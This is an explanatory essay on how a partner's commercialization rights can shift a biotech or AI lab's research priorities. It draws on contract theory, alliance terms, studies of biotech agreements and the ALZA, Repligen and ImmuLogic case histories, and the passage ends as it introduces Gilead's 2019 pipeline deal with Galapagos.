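# How commercialization rights held by a partner can reshape a lab's research priorities

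## What are commercialization rights, and how does a partner come to hold them?

Commercialization rights are contractual rights to sell, license or build products on the results of a laboratory's research. A company can hold them without owning any part of the laboratory. They usually come from an agreement between a smaller firm that does the research and needs money (the lab) and a larger firm that pays for some of that research in return for rights (the partner). If the two firms stay separate and share the work, costs and proceeds under a contract, the arrangement is called an alliance. Biotechnology firms and drug companies have signed alliances since at least the 1970s, and AI developers have more recently signed comparable agreements with the cloud companies that supply their computing power. Whether a partner's rights also change what the lab chooses to study is harder to establish.

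### Why a lab signs away future sales

A new drug earns nothing for years. FDA's *The Drug Development Process* starts with preclinical research, which tests basic safety in the laboratory and in animals. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. Phase III tests whether the drug helps, in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. The regulator then reviews the data and approves or refuses the drug. According to FDA's *Step 3*, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25–30% from Phase III, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials succeed. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of published figures in *Need for NAMs* and found a somewhat higher range of 9 to 20 in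 a hundred. Several of them work for groups opposed to animal testing, though the low success rate is not disputed. They also cite estimates that each successful drug takes more than 13 years and costs up to $6 billion, roughly three quarters of which is spent on failures.

A lab at the preclinical stage has no sales to pay for any of this. It can sell shares, but that raises little compared with what it needs. The median venture capital round for a preclinical company was $29 million in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report*. In the same months, the largest drug companies paid a median of $40 million at signature for rights to preclinical projects. The two medians describe different sets of labs, and the large companies presumably pick the more promising ones, so a lab can't assume that both sums are available to it. Still, a licence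 can bring in as much as a funding round. Licensing becomes more attractive when investors hold back, as they did in 2025, when money shifted from venture rounds towards payments at signature, according to BioSpace's *Early-Stage Biotechs Feel the Squeeze as Funding Favors Derisked Assets*.

The partner also has resources that a small lab would take a decade to build, such as a sales force and people who have run large trials. The deal lets the partner buy a product before anyone knows whether it works, without paying the full price in advance. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances* describes this as buying on a "pay-as-you-go installment plan".

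### How this differs from selling shares

Commercialization rights give a partner a claim on specified results, but no stake in anything else the lab does. An investor who buys shares, or equity, owns part of the whole company instead. Those shares gain value if any of the company's projects does well, and they often carry votes, but they give the investor no claim on a particular molecule.

Founders also give up different things when they sell shares and when they license a drug. Suppose investors value a lab at $100 million before putting in $25 million for new shares. The founders and earlier investors now own 80% of the company, and so 80% of its stake in every drug it develops. If the lab instead raises the $25 million by licensing its best drug, they still own the whole company, but it will collect only a small percentage of that drug's sales and cannot sell the same rights to anyone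 else.

Labs do weigh selling shares against signing an alliance. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, describe how ImmuLogic, a developer of allergy drugs, faced this choice in March 1991. Its managers feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran low on cash and then demand concessions. ImmuLogic sold shares to the public in May, which put it in a stronger bargaining position when it signed an alliance in December, and it kept an equal role in planning US marketing.

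In 1978, the drug-delivery firm ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy obtained preferred shares with 80% of the votes, along with the right to license and manufacture any of ALZA's current or future products. Milder deals that combine shares with commercialization rights remain fairly common. The law firm Goodwin found an equity grant in 22% of the agreements it reviewed for 2025.

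### One alliance from signature to sale

An invented lab can illustrate the terms of these contracts. It has thirty scientists and an antibody that calms an overactive immune system, and it signs with a large drug company on terms near the middle of the market. Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) puts the median early-stage deal at $470 million, of which 3.7% comes at signature, about a third during development and most of the rest only after large sales. The invented contract follows those proportions and adds $18 million for research, which Goodwin's total excludes.

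| Event | Year | Payment to the lab | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0 | $17 million | $17 million |
| Research at the lab | 1–3 | $18 million | $35 million |
| Partner takes up its option | 3 | $25 million | $60 million |
| Phase I begins | 4 | $8 million | $68 million |
| Phase II begins | 5 | $20 million | $88 million |
| Phase III begins | 7 | $40 million | $128 million |
| Approval | 11 | $60 million | $188 million |
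| Annual sales pass $500 million | 13 | $50 million | $238 million |
| Annual sales pass $1 billion | 14 | $100 million | $338 million |
| Annual sales pass $2 billion | 16 | $150 million | $488 million |

The $17 million is the upfront payment. Future's *Nonbinding Term Sheet for Research* (2022), a template for such deals, defines this as a single, nonrefundable payment. In exchange, the partner receives an option (or opt-in right) to take a licence to the project later, on terms the two firms agree now. Only 17% of the deals in Goodwin's review had an opt-in. Without one, the partner would typically take its licence on the day it signs the deal.

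The contract also has to specify what the partner may eventually sell. The licence's field of use, meaning the products or purposes it will cover, is inflammatory disease. The lab keeps its antibody-screening method and a small cancer programme as carve-outs, meaning technology or work that the contract expressly excludes from the partner's rights.

The partner then pays $6 million a year in research funding for three years, enough for about half the lab's scientists. A joint committee meets every quarter, and the partner has the casting vote on which version of the antibody goes forward. That vote is a control right, a contractual right to make or block a particular decision. Control rights matter because nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen in a research project. They also help guard against project substitution, which means using a partner's money for research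 other than the project it was meant to fund. The partner cannot watch the scientists all day, and the lab has a reason to move some of their time to the cancer programme, whose profits it would not have to share.

At the end of the third year, the lab hands over its data and the partner takes up the option for $25 million. (AstraZeneca paid Pinetree Therapeutics the same amount when it took up its option on a cancer antibody in April 2026, BioWorld reported.) The partner now has an exclusive licence, which lets it use the technology and prevents the lab from licensing it to others. This is the usual form, and 73% of the deals in Goodwin's review were exclusive licences with a royalty.

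Exclusivity exposes the lab to shelving, in which the partner holds the rights to a project without developing it and nobody else is allowed to. A diligence obligation protects the lab by requiring the partner to put a stated or reasonable level of effort into developing what it has licensed. Because the parties may disagree about what is reasonable, some contracts set dates. The law firm Troutman (2025) describes licences with specific benchmarks and a right to terminate if the partner misses them. The invented contract gives the partner eighteen months to begin Phase I.

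From here the lab depends on milestone payments, each due when a stated event occurs, such as the start of a trial or a revenue target. Their face value overstates what the lab can expect to receive. If the drug faces the odds on the FDA's page, the $8 million for starting Phase I is nearly certain, but the $20 million for Phase II has a 70% chance of being paid, the $40 million for Phase III about 23%, and the $60 million for approval about 6%. On average, the $128 million of trial and approval payments comes to about $35 million, before discounting for the delay. The same caution applies to the industry's headline figures. J.P. Morgan (2026) calculated that drug companies announced $221.1 billion of licensing deals in the first nine months of 2026, of which only 6% was upfront cash.

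Now suppose that the Phase II results are middling. The partner has a termination right, which lets it end the agreement for any reason on ninety days' notice. Eli Lilly left its alliance with the biotechnology firm Repligen in 1995, three months after extending it. According to Lerner and Merges, the explanation was shifting internal priorities. The invented contract also provides for reversion, the return of rights to the lab when the partner stops work or leaves. If the partner leaves, the lab keeps the $88 million it has received so far and regains the rights to a drug with a mediocre record, but nobody is paying for the next trial.

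If the drug reaches the market, the lab collects a percentage of sales, called a royalty or revenue share. Goodwin's median rates for early-stage deals run from 4.5% in the lowest tier to 8% in the highest. If the lower rate applies to the first $500 million of annual sales and the higher rate to everything above, the lab receives $46.5 million on annual sales of $800 million. The partner keeps the other $753.5 million, from which it must cover manufacturing, marketing and the trials it paid for.

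These numbers are only plausible mid-range values. Shah, Vaughan and Ledley (2023), in *Comparing the economic terms of biotechnology licenses from academic institutions*, examined 916 licences between firms, many of them from an earlier period, and found a median deal size of just $31.0 million and a median royalty of 8%. Firms also trade money for control. Repligen accepted a 5% royalty, lower than it had first planned, in exchange for keeping control of manufacturing and selling the finished drug to Lilly at a price above its expected cost.

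### AI labs and their cloud partners

AI labs' partnership agreements have many terms in common. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes equity, revenue shares, exclusivity terms and commitments by the labs to spend much of the investment on the partner's cloud services. More than one of the agreements gave the cloud company access to core technology, in some cases with rights to test or commercialize it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology are the best-known example. The FTC counted over $20 billion of investment across the three partnerships by January 2025.

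If a partner's commercial interest steered the research at these labs, safety research and basic research might suffer. Safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended, and on finding and limiting the harm they could do. Basic research aims at understanding rather than a product. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's guide to research statistics, defines it in much the same way, and Eurostat's *Basic research* (2021) adds that the results have no direct or immediate commercial benefits. The categories overlap, since a study of how a neural network represents what it has learned may be both. Other safety research clearly serves a product. A partner that wants to sell a chatbot, for example, may be glad to pay for testing it for dangerous answers before its launch. The division of labour is sharper in drug development, where, as Shah and colleagues note, universities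 and government laboratories do most of the basic research and companies do almost all of the development.

### Having a right, using it, and not needing to

These agreements raise three separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: whether the partner can direct the lab's research, whether it does, and whether the lab changes its research without being asked, to please the partner. People who worry about these agreements often treat the three questions as one.

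Whether a partner can direct research depends mostly on the contract. In the hypothetical alliance, the partner can choose the antibody but has no control over the cancer programme.

Learning how much a partner's rights influenced research requires a history of what happened after the contract was signed. On paper, few partners have held more power than Ciba-Geigy did over ALZA. Besides its votes, it had eight of the eleven board seats and a supermajority on the joint committee that approved research projects. Yet ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, Lerner and Merges report, and in November 1981 the frustrated partner agreed to end the alliance and sell back its shares. The FTC's staff found a similar gap between formal rights and practice in AI, where the cloud companies varied in how much they had exercised their rights to consult and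 advise.

A lab that changes course without being asked leaves much less evidence. Suppose a scientist at the invented lab notices the antibody doing something odd to nerve cells, well outside the field of use. The partner's decision on the $25 million option is eight months away, and the research director moves her onto the data the partner will want to see. The contract has no clause about nerve cells, and the minutes would show no vote or instruction against following up the finding. The director might have done the same to impress a venture capitalist, or because the finding looked like a dead end. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing labs that sold such rights with similar labs that raised money another way.

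## Why would a right to sell the results change what gets researched?

Economists' fairly standard answer is that a right to sell the results can change what gets researched even if the partner gives no orders. It comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements whose parties cannot write down, or could not prove in court, everything that matters to them. Although a lab and its partner can agree on who will own a discovery, they cannot usefully agree that the scientists will think hard about the right problem. They have to rely instead on what each side stands to gain, which depends heavily on who holds the rights to the results.

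### Who should own the discovery

Aghion and Tirole modelled a research unit and a customer for its discoveries in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). The chance of a discovery depends on the research unit's effort and the customer's investment. No court could enforce either, and nobody can describe the discovery in advance, so the contract can only settle who will own it. If the research unit owns it, the customer must bargain for a licence, and the research unit can expect a good part of the value. The research unit has nothing left to sell if the customer owns the discovery, so it has less reason to put in effort. Ownership should therefore go to whichever side's contribution matters more.

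A shortage of cash can keep a lab from owning its discoveries, even when lab ownership would create more value. Suppose a discovery has an expected value of $10 million when the lab owns it, and the lab and its partner would split this evenly. If the partner owns it, the lab works less hard and the expected value drops to $6 million, all of which goes to the partner. Leaving aside the cost of the effort, lab ownership is worth $4 million more in total, but the partner prefers $6 million to $5 million. A lab with money could pay the partner $2 million at signing to give up ownership, and both would come out ahead. A lab without money can't make that offer, so a partner that dictates the terms will keep the rights, even though the research will be worse.

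Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants. Ownership affected how much the players invested and how they divided the revenue, much as the theory predicts. But the cash problem eased when players could communicate. Real firms talk for months before they sign, so the problem may be milder in practice than in the model. It probably doesn't disappear, since Lerner and Merges found that labs with more money kept more control in their alliances.

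The discussion so far concerns how hard a lab works on one project, but a lab with several must also decide which of them gets the effort.

### When only some of the work earns money

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher can spend an hour drilling basic skills, which the tests measure, or encouraging curiosity, which they don't. A bonus for scores raises the return on drilling but not on encouraging curiosity. Teachers may work harder overall, but they spend less time encouraging curiosity.

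If hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks, the worker will spend all their time on the measured task if it carries any bonus, because they shift time towards whatever pays more for the next hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on people being willing to do some work without extra pay, which seems a safe assumption about scientists.

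The result can also go the other way. In their two-task example, the best bonus for the measured task depends on the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow, because it now encourages both.

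In a drug alliance, milestone payments reward work on the product but not work on an unexpected finding about nerve cells. If the two kinds of work mostly compete for the same scientists, the finding will tend to get less attention.

Employers can also direct effort by making other tasks less attractive, which Holmstrom and Milgrom use to explain why some jobs have so many rules. A salesperson on commission loses money by running errands in working hours, so the employer has less reason to ban errands than with an office worker on a fixed wage. The bans should be strictest where performance in the main job is hardest to measure. An employer may even sensibly forbid a more valuable pastime and allow a less valuable one, because the more valuable one would absorb too much time. Research done for a partner is very hard to measure, and surprising results tend to absorb a scientist's time, so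 the partner may have reason to restrict work on them even when it is valuable.

### The partner's threat to leave

From the partner's side, the same problem is project substitution, in which the lab shifts effort from the partner's project to other work. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, modeled this and tested the model on real contracts. The industry executives they interviewed described it as a major worry. A lab's scientists may be tempted to work on the lab's own drugs or on academic research, since many of them are former academics who would like to publish.

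In some alliances, the partner can specify the research in a contract that a court could enforce. Eli Lilly's 2001 agreement with Isis Pharmaceuticals concerned a single compound, ISIS 3521, which the contract identified by its patent sequence, so anyone could tell whether the scientists were working on it. Novartis's 1999 agreement with Cubist was for finding and validating "a limited number of antibacterial targets", which could cover many things. Lerner and Malmendier call research of the Isis kind contractible. Their model mainly covers the Cubist kind, where the partner can see what the lab did but could not prove it to a judge.

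The partner invests a sum I, and the lab then either concentrates on the agreed product or diverts effort to broader research. The product is worth N if the lab concentrates and a smaller amount, n, if it diverts. The broader results are worth B to the lab if it diverts and a smaller amount, b, if it concentrates. The partner sees which the lab chose, then decides whether to continue or terminate.

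If the partner continues, it pays the lab C and takes only the product, and the lab keeps the broader results. If the partner terminates, it pays T and takes both. But without the lab's help it can realize only a share α of the product's value, and it can extract only a share ε of what the broader results would be worth to the lab. The payoffs below are before subtracting the partner's investment.

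| | Partner continues | Partner terminates |
|---|---|---|
| Lab concentrates | Partner: N − C. Lab: b + C | Partner: αN + εb − T. Lab: T |
| Lab diverts | Partner: n − C. Lab: B + C | Partner: αn + εB − T. Lab: T |

For the threat to work, the partner must prefer to leave a lab that diverted and to stay with one that concentrated. Comparing the two columns in each row gives a single condition:

(1 − α)n − εB ≤ C − T < (1 − α)N − εb

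The left-hand side is what the partner would lose by leaving a lab that diverted. The partner will leave such a lab only if not paying C saves it at least that much. The right-hand side is what the partner would lose by leaving a lab that did as agreed. The saving must be smaller than this, or the partner will leave whether or not the lab diverted. When both conditions hold, a lab that diverts gets T and a lab that concentrates gets b + C, which is always more under the model's assumptions.

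A partner with no such clause gets only n − I, because the lab will divert. If that is negative, the partner won't fund the research. The clause is worth having when it costs the partner less than the lab's concentration adds, that is, when (1 − α)n − εB < N − max(n, I). If the left-hand side is negative, the clause costs the partner nothing, since the fear of losing everything is enough to stop the lab from diverting.

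The lab's lack of money also matters, because a lab with cash could agree to pay the partner on termination, and the partner would no longer need to offer anything extra for continuing. The clause would then cost no more than a fully specified contract, and the two firms might use it whether or not they could name a product. Lerner and Malmendier therefore expect vague research to be linked to this clause only among labs that are short of money.

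One weakness of the clause is that the firms can renegotiate. Once the lab has diverted resources, both firms can usually make more by carrying on than by splitting up, so the lab has an incentive to propose new terms and the partner has an incentive to accept them. A lab that foresees this may ignore the threat of a split. Lerner and Malmendier analyze renegotiation in an appendix and find that the clause remains the best choice in a narrower range of cases, mainly those where the partner can do well without the lab.

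In the model's solution, the partner never terminates, because the lab concentrates to avoid termination. So a partner's rights could change a lab's research even if the partner never uses them.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented lab's antibody is worth $20 million to the partner if the scientists concentrate on it, and $8 million if they spend much of their time on nerve cells. The nerve-cell research is worth $4 million to the lab in know-how and reputation, which no contract can take away. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the lab loses everything on termination, which is simpler but less realistic. The nerve-cell research would also produce patents worth another $3 million to the lab, or $1 million to the partner.

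If the lab keeps those patents after the partner terminates, diverting is worth $7 million to the lab, so the partner must offer at least that much for compliance. If the partner takes the patents, diverting is worth only $4 million, and an offer of $4 million is enough. The clause transferring the patents therefore saves the partner $3 million at the lab's expense. It is the opposite of the reversion term in the lab's original contract.

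Whether the lab believes the threat depends on how much of the antibody's value the partner could realize alone. Suppose the partner could realize half. After a diversion, it can stay and receive $8 million minus the payment, or leave with $4 million of antibody value and $1 million of patents. It will leave if the payment is $3 million or more. After compliance, it can stay and receive $20 million minus the payment, or leave with $10 million, so it will stay if the payment is below $10 million. An offer of $4 million meets both conditions. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

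| Share of the antibody's value the partner could realize alone | Partner leaves after diversion if the payment is at least | Partner stays after compliance if the payment is below | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | $2 million | None |
| 75% | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| 25% | $5 million | $15 million | $5 million |
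| 10% | $6.2 million | $18 million | $6.2 million |

If a partner that could realize only 10% of the value alone offers the lab $4 million, its threat to leave if the lab diverts work to side research isn't believable. After a diversion, the partner would get $4 million by staying and $1.8 million by leaving, so it would stay, and the lab would collect the payment on top of its $7 million of side research. To make the threat believable, the partner has to promise the lab more money, because leaving then saves it more. A partner that could realize 90% alone would leave even an obedient lab unless the payment were under $2 million, which is too little to make obedience worthwhile for the lab.

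In these cases the clause prevents a loss, because diverting reduces the antibody's value by $12 million and produces only $7 million of side research. But the partner ignores the side research when deciding what to deter, so the same clause can also block worthwhile work. Suppose diverting would reduce the antibody's value only to $15 million, and the partner could realize 70% of that alone. The two projects together would be worth $22 million, against $20 million if the lab concentrates. The partner still prefers to deter the side research, because paying $4 million for compliance leaves it with $16 million instead of $15 million. Its threat to leave is credible, because after a diversion it would get $11.5 million by leaving and $11 million by staying. The lab therefore drops the side research. As in Aghion and Tirole's cash problem, a lab with $2 million to spare could pay the partner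 to give up the clause, and both would gain.

### What 580 contracts show

Lerner and Malmendier tested the model on 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001, taken from the files of the consulting firm Recombinant Capital. They left out deals with universities, marketing-only deals and renegotiations. In 37% of the agreements the parties could not specify a lead product, and in another 11% it was unclear whether they could.

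The labs had opportunities to divert effort, since the median lab had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years. In a random sample of 100 contracts, the labs' patents cited an average of 26.9 non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, compared with 13.7 for their partners' patents. This is consistent with the labs having more academic interests than their partners, but it doesn't show that any lab misused a partner's money.

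Almost every contract allowed someone to terminate under some conditions. In 39% the partner could do so unconditionally, and in 11% it also received broad rights to the results. The 39% slightly overstates unconditional rights because it includes rights to terminate for breach, on the argument that these work much like open-ended ones in practice. The partner had both unconditional termination and broad rights in 15% of the agreements with no specifiable lead product and in 9% of the others. After adjusting for factors including the date, the type of product and the lab's finances, Lerner and Malmendier estimated that the lack of a lead product roughly doubled the odds of this combination.

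When the research was vague, termination rights were more common in combination with broad rights, but not on their own. This detail best supports their theory, because partners who simply wanted a way out of uncertain projects would have asked for termination rights and had little use for broad rights.

The link was stronger among labs with low net income, as the model predicts. For labs below the median, having no lead product was associated with 0.17 more of these termination rights per contract, compared with 0.07 for labs above it. The average across all contracts was only 0.15. The estimate for the richer labs was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but so was the difference between the two groups, so this is weak support for the model. Net income is also a rough measure of which labs are short of cash, since a lab can only run a large loss if somebody has funded it. When Lerner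 and Malmendier divided the labs by cash holdings instead, the pattern was similar but less clear.

Bargaining power could explain some of this, since a lab with no product to show may have to accept worse terms. But the link was stronger among labs that prestigious banks had taken public, and those labs presumably had more bargaining power. That difference was not statistically significant either, and Lerner and Malmendier accept that they can't rule out bargaining power as an explanation.

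Of the agreements without a lead product, 85% did not have the clause. Lerner and Malmendier point out that their sample, which comes from public filings, overrepresents large labs and so probably understates how common the clause was. Even so, most partners in the sample funded vague research without the contract that is optimal in the model. They may have relied on joint committees, on reputation or on the prospect of another deal. The study provides reasonable evidence that partners feared project substitution and wrote terms to deter it, but it has no data on what the scientists did afterwards.

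### Reasons the effect could be small, or the reverse

The partner's money may enlarge all of the lab's research, including the parts the partner has no interest in. Suppose the invented lab could have afforded only fifteen scientists on its own, with three of them on open-ended work. With the partner's money it has thirty, with four on open-ended work. The share of scientists doing open-ended work has fallen from 20% to 13%, so the lab's priorities have shifted, but more basic research gets done.

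A partner may be willing to fund a lab only with the clause. If the investment in the worked example were $10 million, the partner would not fund a lab that it expected to divert and deliver an $8 million antibody. With the clause, and a 50% share it could realize alone, the partner expects $20 million, which leaves $6 million after the investment and the $4 million payment. Without the clause, the lab might therefore get no funding, and it might do less side research than it would under the partner's restrictions.

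Side research may also improve the product, which the model rules out by assuming that diversion always lowers the product's value. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) discuss an argument by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal that a firm can exploit its competitors' discoveries only if it does research of its own. If so, the nerve-cell work might help the lab recognize a side effect of the antibody or understand a rival's paper about it. In the first version of their study, Lerner and Malmendier (2005) cite research on drug companies that encouraged their scientists to do basic research and had substantially higher research productivity than their peers. This could be partly because successful companies can afford to give their scientists more freedom. But if the benefit is real, a well-informed partner would want to leave room for some side research, and might even pay for it.

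Freedom also helps a lab recruit. Lerner and Malmendier cite work by the economist Scott Stern showing that scientists accept lower pay to do more science-oriented research, so a lab that gives up this freedom may have to pay them more. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, argue that the choice is between creative control for the scientists and focus for the firm, and that academic freedom can be indispensable early in research. A partner that insists on focus too early could end up with a worse project. This risk should restrain a patient partner, but perhaps not one that needs a new drug soon.

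### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theory doesn't predict the size of the effect, or even its direction if side research helps the product enough, but it does suggest what to look for.

1. After signing, a lab should devote a smaller share of its work to topics outside the partner's rights than a similar lab that raised the same amount by selling shares. If both labs change in the same way, the cause is more likely to be growth or the need for revenue than commercialization rights.
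2. The shift should be largest where the contract names no product and the partner takes broad rights on termination. If a termination right alone has just as much effect, Lerner and Malmendier's explanation is probably wrong.
3. Labs with cash should keep more of the side research that is worth more than it costs the product, because they can pay for the freedom to do it. This prediction fails if rich and poor labs drop such work equally often.
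4. Labs whose partners could not manage without them should divert more freely, whatever the contract allows. So should labs whose partners could manage so easily that they would leave anyway.
5. Some of the change should come before the partner's decisions and without any vote or termination. If labs change course only after a partner intervenes, then anticipation matters little, and it is enough to study how partners use their control rights.
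6. If the money matters more than the rights, the total amount of side research should rise after signing, even if its share falls. If side research improves the product, labs that do more of it should also deliver better products to their partners, and experienced partners should be less inclined to restrict it.

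## How much control do drug companies get over a biotech's research, and how do they use it?

Drug companies usually get a lot of control over the drug they license and rather little over the rest of the lab. The contracts show this fairly clearly, but it is harder to find out how the companies use their control, since firms rarely publish what their joint committees decided. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few case histories.

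### What 200 contracts gave the partner

Lerner and Merges studied 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995 in which a biotechnology firm did research for a drug company or another biotechnology firm. For each contract, they recorded which of 25 control rights went to the partner. In a supplement, they tabulated how often each pair of rights appeared together, and the approximate shares below are calculated from that table.

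| What the partner could do | Share of the 200 alliances |
|---|---|
| Shelve a project | 93% |
| Market the product alone | 81% |
| Manage the clinical trials | 57% |
| Take a licence after the alliance expires | 45% |
| Delay publications | 35% |
| End the alliance without cause | 32% |
| Sit on the lab's board | 21% |
| Suppress publications | 18% |
| End particular projects | 12% |
| Own the lab's core technology | 7% |
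| Control the alliance's top committee | 6% |

On average, the partner held about nine of the 25 rights. This doesn't fit the claim in The Business of Biotechnology that the drug company normally keeps "the vast majority of control rights". Part of the gap may arise because Lerner and Merges left out any right that appeared in more than 95% of the contracts. The rights near the top of the table also matter much more to a drug's future than most of the others.

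A partner with the first three rights can decide whether anybody develops the drug, how the trials proceed and how to sell it. These rights don't cover projects that the lab has never licensed. Only about one partner in eight could end particular projects, and fewer still owned the lab's core technology or controlled the alliance's top committee.

Partners with power over the lab as a whole tended to own shares in it. The partner had a seat on the lab's board in about 42 of the alliances, and in 93% of those it also held equity. A partner with only a licence would usually have had no vote on how the lab spent its own money.

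Nearly half of the partners could delay or suppress the scientists' publications. This right doesn't let a partner choose a research topic, and it may even work against the partner, because it gives scientists who want to publish one more reason to spend time on other projects.

### Labs with money keep more rights, but not many more

The study's best-known result is that labs with more money gave up fewer rights, but the effect is small. In one regression, which covers about 180 of the alliances, an extra $100 million of assets (in 1995 dollars) goes with 0.8 fewer rights for the partner, and few labs' assets differed by nearly that much. Repligen, which signed with Eli Lilly in 1992, had $41 million, considerably more than the average lab in the sample. By this estimate, a lab of Repligen's size would give up only about a third of a right fewer than a lab with no assets. The lab's finances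 and patents, together with stock market conditions, explain only 5% or 6% of the variation between contracts.

Some other results suggest that firms were bargaining over who got what, as well as looking for the arrangement that would produce the best research. Labs with little money gave up more rights when they had more patents related to the project, while labs with plenty of money gave up fewer. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't predict this pattern. In their model, ownership goes to the side whose contribution matters more, unless the lab is short of cash. Lerner and Merges say the pattern raises questions about whether firms design alliances to maximize their joint value.

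Partners also received somewhat more rights when the project was at an early stage. This also fits the theory poorly, because the lab's own effort should matter most in early research. But the correlation is weak, and labs with early projects may simply have had less money.

Counting rights is a crude way to measure control, because a board seat counts as much as the power to shelve a drug. In *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances*, Haeussler and Higgins (2012) asked biotechnology firms which rights they wanted. The answers fell into two groups, one for research and the other for commercial work. Firms tended to prefer the rights that matched what they were good at or planned to become good at. A lab that has never fought a patent lawsuit, for instance, may be glad to let a large drug company run one. So a lab that gives up ten rights has not necessarily lost more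 control over its research than a lab that gives up six.

### Alliances from lean years

If a shortage of cash forces labs to give up control that they would use better than their partners, alliances signed when investors were holding back should do worse. Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, tested this on 200 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 1995. The agreements that did significantly worse were those that firms signed when little outside equity was available and that gave the partner most of the control.

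The published version, *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003), adds that partners were more likely to get most of the control when financing was scarce. According to *The Business of Biotechnology*, alliances formed in these periods were also less likely to lead to an approved drug.

When biotechnology firms are raising little equity, their partners seem to get more of the important rights, though perhaps not more rights overall. Lerner and Merges found essentially no correlation between how many of all 25 rights a partner held and how much equity biotechnology firms had raised in the previous quarter. They did find a correlation for the five rights they considered most important for managing an alliance, which cover clinical trials, process development, manufacturing and marketing.

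Partner control is one possible reason for the poor results, and weaker drugs are another. Strong labs can often wait for the market to recover, so the labs that sign in a bad year may have weaker drugs as well as less bargaining power.

The evidence on renegotiation makes explanations of this kind less convincing on their own. Lerner and colleagues found that when the stock market recovered, firms were disproportionately likely to renegotiate agreements they had signed when money was scarce. A partner with a binding contract will normally accept new terms only if they leave it better off, either because the lab pays for them or because the project will go better. Renegotiation therefore suggests that the two firms could have divided control better in the first place if the lab had had money. Some labs may also have got new terms by threatening to work less hard.

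These studies measure how the licensed projects turned out. A drug can fail under a partner's control even if the lab never changed its research, and a lab can drop promising side research while the licensed drug succeeds. Finding out whether partners redirected a lab's work requires looking at individual alliances.

### ALZA, Repligen and ImmuLogic

ALZA came closest to giving up control of its whole lab. By January 1978 it had nearly used up its bank credit, was violating several loan covenants and could not sell shares, partly because investors thought it had been too optimistic. Besides its majorities on ALZA's board and research committee, Ciba-Geigy gained the power to block any other alliance ALZA proposed. This let it block the most obvious source of money for research it didn't want.

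Money was probably not the only reason for these terms. Lerner and Merges point out that ALZA's leaders had shown little ability to direct the firm's research during the 1970s, so Ciba-Geigy may have concluded that it had little to lose by taking over. But ALZA's researchers resisted, and the alliance ended in 1981. Even a committee that can reject projects can't easily make reluctant scientists work well on others. Lerner and Merges don't list the projects that Ciba-Geigy tried to start or stop, so it is unclear how much ALZA's research changed in the nearly four years before the firms separated.

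Repligen was in a much better position when it signed with Lilly in May 1992. The project, an antibody treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, was at a very early stage. Both firms wanted to manage the clinical trials, control the marketing and manufacture the drug, and they negotiated over these rights for a long time. Lilly got the marketing rights, while Repligen got a great deal of control over its lead product and the manufacturing rights, unless it ran into severe trouble with regulators.

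Lilly also got extensive rights to review Repligen's "tangential product development activities." This roughly fits Lerner and Malmendier's model, since a lab is most likely to drift towards its own interests in work at the edge of a project. Unexpected findings would also turn up there. There is no record of whether Lilly ever used the review to stop such work.

The first drug from Repligen's alliance with Lilly reached Phase I in thirteen months. But Lilly's priorities shifted in 1995 and it stopped paying for the work, so Repligen's right to decide how to develop its lead product was of limited use after that.

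ImmuLogic, which had gone public before negotiating an alliance, kept many control rights when it signed with Marion Merrell Dow. The trade magazine *In Vivo* called the deal "a partnership in fact as well as name". Both ImmuLogic and Repligen issued press releases advertising the rights they had kept, and analysts approved, so keeping control may also help a lab raise money later.

A lab with an attractive product will find it easier both to sell shares and to find a partner. ImmuLogic's allergy drugs may have appealed to Marion Merrell Dow for the same reasons they appealed to investors. This one case can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the product, so it doesn't show that labs in general should sell shares before looking for a partner.

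### Gilead's option on a whole pipeline

Ciba-Geigy's right to license any present or future ALZA product has a modern counterpart. In July 2019, the US drug company Gilead agreed to pay Galapagos, a Belgian biotechnology firm, $3.95 billion upfront and to buy $1.1 billion of its shares. In return, Gilead received rights outside Europe to all of Galapagos's current and future drugs for ten years.

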